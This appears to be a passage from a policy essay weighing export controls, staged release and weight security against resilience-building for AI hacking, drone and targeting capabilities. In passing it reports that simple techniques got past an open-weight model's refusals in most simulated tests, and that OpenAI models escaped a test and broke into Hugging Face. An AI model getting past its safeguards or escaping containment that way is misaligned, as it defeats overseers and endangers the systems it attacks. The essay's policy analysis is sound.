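The wording fits a spyware company's products better than it fits a general-purpose model. OpenAI trained GPT-6.2 Astra to do many things, so a lawyer could argue that it was not "specially designed" to hack, however good it is at hacking. An agent program that connects such a model to hacking tools might qualify, but the arrangement exempts software that anyone can download. Software of that kind is behind much of the recent rise in AI-driven attacks in Britain.

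Members could rewrite the definition to cover any system that can break into a well-defended network on its own. They would then have to agree on a test for this ability and decide whether answering a foreign customer's question counts as an export, and Russia could veto the result.

### How long each control can delay a capability

The delay from chip controls depends on how fast developers learn to do more with less. If a restricted company has 1/k of the computing power of its rivals, and the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor r each year, the company reaches that capability later by

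t = log k / log r

A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute is 2.1 years behind if the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, one year behind if it falls tenfold, and seven months behind if it falls 50-fold. Open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, have a measured lag of four to ten months. This is at the short end of that range, probably because distillation and published research help the followers. If export rules only halve a developer's compute, and the rest of the gap comes from money, the rules add less than four months of delay at the tenfold rate.

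The other controls mostly delay particular users.

| Control | Main ways round it | Plausible delay |
|---|---|---|
| Chip licences and the remote-access rule | Smuggling, front companies, Huawei chips | Months for frontier models, almost none for drone guidance |
| Secure storage of weights | Top-priority state operations, distillation | Until open-weight models catch up, now about 4–10 months |
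| Staged release | Stolen accounts, similar models from other companies | Weeks to months |
| US government review | Open models, foreign developers | Up to 30 days |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | Chinese or Iranian suppliers, smaller drones | Possibly years for a large drone if no other supplier will sell, none for small ones |
| Wassenaar controls on intrusion tools | Free software, non-members | The time a licence takes, and only for specialised products |

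These figures are rough, and the delays can't simply be added together. Protecting a model's weights for two years stops helping after ten months if an equally good model is free to download by then. Chip controls can delay the arrival of that freely available model, which makes secure storage and staged release more useful.

A short delay can still help if defenders can act quickly. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think a few weeks' lead may have given the companies that used Mythos enough time to repair their software. A waterworks that can install updates only when it stops its pumps may need more time than any of the access controls provides.

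## Should states try to stop the spread or prepare for it?

When a control delays a dangerous capability by only a few months, a government can tighten the control or prepare for it to fail. Some writers want to deny dangerous AI to terrorists for as long as possible. Others would use restrictions only to gain time, and still others would work mainly on making attacks less harmful, regardless of who has the technology.

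### The case for denial

The best-known plan for stopping the spread is in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI, and Eric Schmidt, whose company makes the Hornet drone. Governments would track high-end chips through shipping records, inventories and location checks built into the chips. AI companies would secure their models' weights and add safeguards against dangerous requests, much as companies that make DNA to order can screen for known pathogens.

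Hendrycks considers it more important to keep out terrorists and disloyal employees than the most capable states. This requires roughly RAND's third or fourth security level, which is much easier to reach than the fifth. Rival powers might cooperate on this, because each is safer if the other's chips stay out of terrorists' hands. The United States similarly benefits when Russia keeps track of its nuclear material.

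Denial is most attractive where a single successful attack would be a disaster, since threats of retaliation may not restrain a small group that hides or expects to die. If n groups have access to a dangerous model and each has an independent chance p of succeeding in a given year, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1,000 groups each have an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. With 100 groups, it is just under 10%. The inputs are invented, but the example shows that denial can be useful even if it doesn't stop every group. The benefit would be smaller if the groups that got past the controls were also the most skilled.

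Safeguards can keep out some attackers while a company keeps a model's weights private. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of the open-weight model GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but British testers also got past another open-weight model's refusals by asking again. The finding supports Hendrycks's third measure but also shows its limit, since an attacker whom Claude refuses can download GLM-5.3.

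### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* makes a separate proposal, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), for rival states that might build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state close to building it alone might soon be able to dominate the others. Under MAIM, the others would threaten to disrupt the project before that happened, by cyberattack or, if that failed, by striking its data centres.

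Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, object that mutual sabotage lacks what made nuclear deterrence effective. A missile launch is unmistakable, while AI improves in small steps, with no obvious point at which to attack. A state might hide its project or rebuild it elsewhere. Sabotage could also start a war, since American policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

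In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, propose a line that states could watch for: a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation with no people involved. They add that deterrence can work without exact lines. The United States has never said precisely which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, for instance, yet no rival has taken down its power grid. They also argue that the danger of war comes from the race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM.

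A harder objection comes from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that gives in to the threat loses its AI programme, and a state that ignores it loses the programme only if the sabotage works. Let V be the value of finishing the project, C the extra cost of being sabotaged rather than stopping voluntarily, and q the chance that sabotage succeeds. Continuing is worthwhile if

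(1 − q) × V > q × C, or q < V / (V + C)

If C is a tenth of V, sabotage deters the project only if its chance of success is above 91%. If C equals V, the chance needs to be just over 50%. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that rivals can raise C in stages and force the state to spend heavily on protecting its data centres. That would make the threat more effective, but the later stages would bring the two sides closer to war.

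Even a credible threat might not last. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that better hardware and algorithms would probably make a regime based on such threats temporary. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* says MAIM assumes that other states can detect some level of progress and interrupt it early enough to prevent smarter-than-human AI. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM may only give states some years to build an inspection system.

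MAIM also does little to stop the spread of existing technology. A strike on a data centre would not remove a model from the computers of people who had already downloaded it, and a drone's guidance software doesn't need a large data centre.

### Using restrictions to gain time

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner accepts that terrorists may one day use AI to cause a catastrophe, but she distinguishes between controlling the most advanced models and controlling a fixed level of capability. Training each year's best model takes an ever larger data centre, so governments can hope to limit who builds it. But a terrorist needs only a model good enough to attack a power grid, and the cost of reaching any given level of capability keeps falling.

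Toner compares AI to uranium in a hypothetical world where the amount needed for a small nuclear bomb shrinks every year. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective. She thinks the same would happen to indefinite controls on AI, which would end with checks on people who own a few powerful chips.

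She proposes using the adaptation buffer instead, the warning time before a frontier capability becomes widely available. In that time, governments could warn the operators of power and water systems and help them change their practices. Security companies could build the new hacking skills into defensive software, and officials could plan for recovery from a major attack.

Keeping new models private for a while lengthens the buffer by delaying the date when attackers get them, so Toner supports limited restrictions. Better forecasting also lengthens it by letting defenders start earlier. If tests in January show that a model will probably be able to attack a certain kind of system by April, and an open-weight equivalent arrives in October, defenders have nine months to prepare instead of six.

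Toner admits that this may not be enough. Infrastructure operators may be unable to change quickly, and several new threats could arrive together. Someone might also find a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, with almost no warning. If AI advances that fast, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances."

The clearest recent example of a buffer for defenders began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back its weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If Fasano and colleagues are right that the two models have similar hacking skills, defenders had about 143 days between the Mythos announcement and the end of Z.ai's delay.

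GLM-5.3 may not have matched Mythos Preview, though. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts it level with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August gives January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. A later comparison points to a similar lag, of five months. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares a model whose weights came out in November with a closed model from June. They did about equally well on three new simulated networks, and neither completed the institute's hardest one.

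### The case for resilience

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2026), two Princeton computer scientists, argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that governments should invest in resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, because they can't stop AI from spreading for long. Controls on nuclear weapons have required inspectors, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. Those controls were partly enforceable because a bomb depends on enriched uranium, which is hard to produce. In Kapoor and Narayanan's view, AI has no equivalent to enriched uranium, since the main techniques are public and other states can match a frontier model within months.

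Serious enforcement would therefore have to go much further than chip rules. Governments would need power over open-weight releases, access to companies' own models, and perhaps researchers who move abroad. Even then, a single discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat the system. The damage would be greater if governments had relied on blocking access to the technology and neglected their defences.

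Kapoor and Narayanan point to the US government's attempt to control encryption, which scrambles messages so only the intended reader can understand them. Officials feared criminals would use it to hide from the police. The government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed a built-in way for officials to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software. Protesters printed encryption code on T-shirts. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption now protects online shopping and banking.

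The comparison with encryption is a good warning about how hard it is to restrict software that people can copy, but weaker evidence that governments shouldn't try. Encryption mainly protects its user, while a hacking model can harm other people. A frontier model also takes far more to produce than encryption code short enough to print on a T-shirt. The need for advanced chips limits who can train such a model first, though it doesn't prevent others from copying the model once its weights are public.

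Kapoor and Narayanan draw a closer parallel with automatic tools for finding software flaws. One kind, called a fuzzer, feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks. These tools have long searched on a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained a lot from them because they had better access to their own systems and paid for much of the development. But the two researchers acknowledge that earlier changes in hacking caused disruption, with teenagers taking down major websites, and they expect AI to put hospitals, schools and power grids in real danger.

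Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, show where preparation can reduce the harm from a capability that has already spread. A government can make an attack harder to attempt or more likely to be punished. It can also make an attempt less likely to succeed, for instance by helping utilities share information about intruders. If the attack succeeds anyway, backup equipment and a repair plan limit how long people go without power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly justifies such work on the grounds that safeguards will probably fail to prevent some incidents.

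Resilience needs money and cooperation from legislators, agencies and thousands of local organisations. A restriction may need only one order to one company, such as the letter that led Anthropic to switch off two models in June. Kapoor and Narayanan think this helps explain why governments favour restrictions, even when resilience would do more good.

### What the dispute is really about

The two positions overlap more than their labels suggest. Toner wants new models to stay private for a while, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that early access for defenders can help. Toner has also found that many supporters of denial, when pressed, want a delay of only a year or two. The two sides disagree more sharply about what to do once a comparable open-weight model exists. To keep denying the capability, governments would have to restrict that model too, including copies from foreign developers.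 Toner, Kapoor and Narayanan would put the effort into defence instead.

The answer depends partly on whom a restriction delays. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) warns that the release date of an equivalent open-weight model doesn't show how long a restriction delays a particular user. A skilled attacker may find a substitute before that date, perhaps through a stolen account, while a less skilled one may need months to make a downloaded model useful. Defenders also need time to find a model they can legally use and to install the fixes it suggests. A restriction that delays defenders more than attackers can make everyone less safe.

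There has been one clear example of that problem. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Aspen Digital's *Beyond model restrictions*, the safeguards on commercial frontier models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help in analysing the attack, so the company used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers.

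The evidence on whether defenders can use the extra time is mixed. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme, users of Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Fixing flaws has been harder than finding them. Aspen Digital reports that Anthropic told the maintainers of open-source projects about an estimated 530 serious flaws, of which they had fixed 75, or 14%, by 22 May. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. More time would help them, but so would paying people to write and check the fixes.

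The release of GLM-5.3 has not settled the argument so far. A few weeks afterwards, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had been open-weight from the start. A wave of reports of critical software flaws, known as "Black October", followed. Lambert (2026) responded in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, which largely stood by the prediction but expressed nervousness about it and conceded that "fine" might understate the disruption.

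Reports of flaws are poor evidence for either side, because a rise may mean that defenders are finding flaws before attackers do. A rise would be evidence of a disaster if hospitals or power companies then suffered many more successful attacks and investigators could link those attacks to open-weight models.

### A drone, a hacking model and a targeting network

It is largely too late to stop the spread of cheap guided drones, because their computers and software are too modest for the chip rules to restrict. Cities and armies need ways to detect and stop drones that have no pilot's signal to jam, such as physical barriers and interceptors. Restrictions can still limit how many drones an attacker gets. Ten are easy to buy unnoticed, but an attacker who wants 200,000, the number in the starting case for a swarm attack, has to place very large orders and obtain explosives for all of them. Police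 can look for those purchases, but that does little against a government with its own factories.

A model that is good at hacking fits Toner's approach best, because a short delay can be worth a lot to a defender who is ready to use it. American officials keep a list of software flaws that attackers are known to exploit. The median time to resolve one fully has risen from 32 to 43 days, according to Aspen Digital. Suppose organisations fix half of the remaining flaws every 43 days. After the 143 days between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, the share left would be

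2^(−143/43) ≈ 10%

That would be a great improvement, but an intruder may need only one of the remaining flaws. Organisations also vary widely around the average. A browser company can send out a fix within days, while a waterworks may have to wait until it next stops its pumps. The waterworks may make better use of a five-month buffer by disconnecting controllers from the internet, fitting mechanical safety valves and practising how to run the plant by hand.

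Shipping security fixes quickly matters even more after an open-weight model arrives. In the Firefox experiment in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), GLM-5.3 had up to 48 hours to turn published fixes into an attack, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Firefox now updates weekly, so a fix that becomes public at a random point in the week waits three and a half days on average for the next update, which is longer than the attack takes. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. The threat varies between browsers, though, since similar attacks on Google Chrome failed after the group had spent about $100,000 on computing.

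States have the best chance of stopping the spread of integrated national targeting networks. The buyer needs sensors, data and trained staff as well as software. Few suppliers can provide all of this, and they can later withhold updates or data. Refusing to sell a network could therefore set a government back by years, unless another supplier steps in or the government has the money and skill to build its own.

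The surveillance part of a targeting network is easier to build than the strike part. A government already has access to phone and identity records, and a general-purpose model can help link them. Foreign export rules would do little to protect its citizens, who would depend on domestic limits on what data officials may buy, combine and keep. For a country that already has a targeting network, preparation also means giving staff the time and authority to reject mistaken targets.

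### Measurements that could change the policy

Better measurements could settle parts of this dispute, especially for hacking models.

| Measurement | Latest figure | Result that would favour longer restrictions | Result that would favour preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until an open-weight model matches a closed one at hacking | 4–7 months | It grows to years | It stays at a few months or shrinks |
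| Time until attackers actually use an equivalent | No reliable public figure | Most attackers need much longer than the release dates suggest | Attackers get one before the open-weight release |
| Time to resolve a flaw that attackers are known to exploit | Median of 43 days | It stays long even when operators get money and help | It falls quickly with help |
| Successful attacks after an open-weight release | Disputed | They rise sharply and defenders don't recover | They rise little, or fall again as defenders adapt |

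The first two measurements need to be read together with the third, because a five-month buffer is ample if operators can fix their systems in two weeks but too short if they need a year. If the buffer shrinks while repairs get slower, neither policy will work well, which is the outcome Toner fears.

Official estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones agree fairly well. CAISI, the American testing centre, found that GLM-5.2 had hacking skills similar to those of a closed model released four months earlier, which matches AISI's result on short tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra can already break into Zero Energy, and the date when an open-weight model first does so will give another measurement of the lag.

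Governments could measure the effect of preparation by offering engineers and AI tools to a randomly chosen half of the water companies that apply. They could then compare how long each half takes to fix serious flaws and to restore service in an exercise. If the companies that got help improved quickly, a short buffer would be much more useful than it is now. If they barely improved, the case for restricting models for longer would be stronger, provided that the restrictions delayed attackers.
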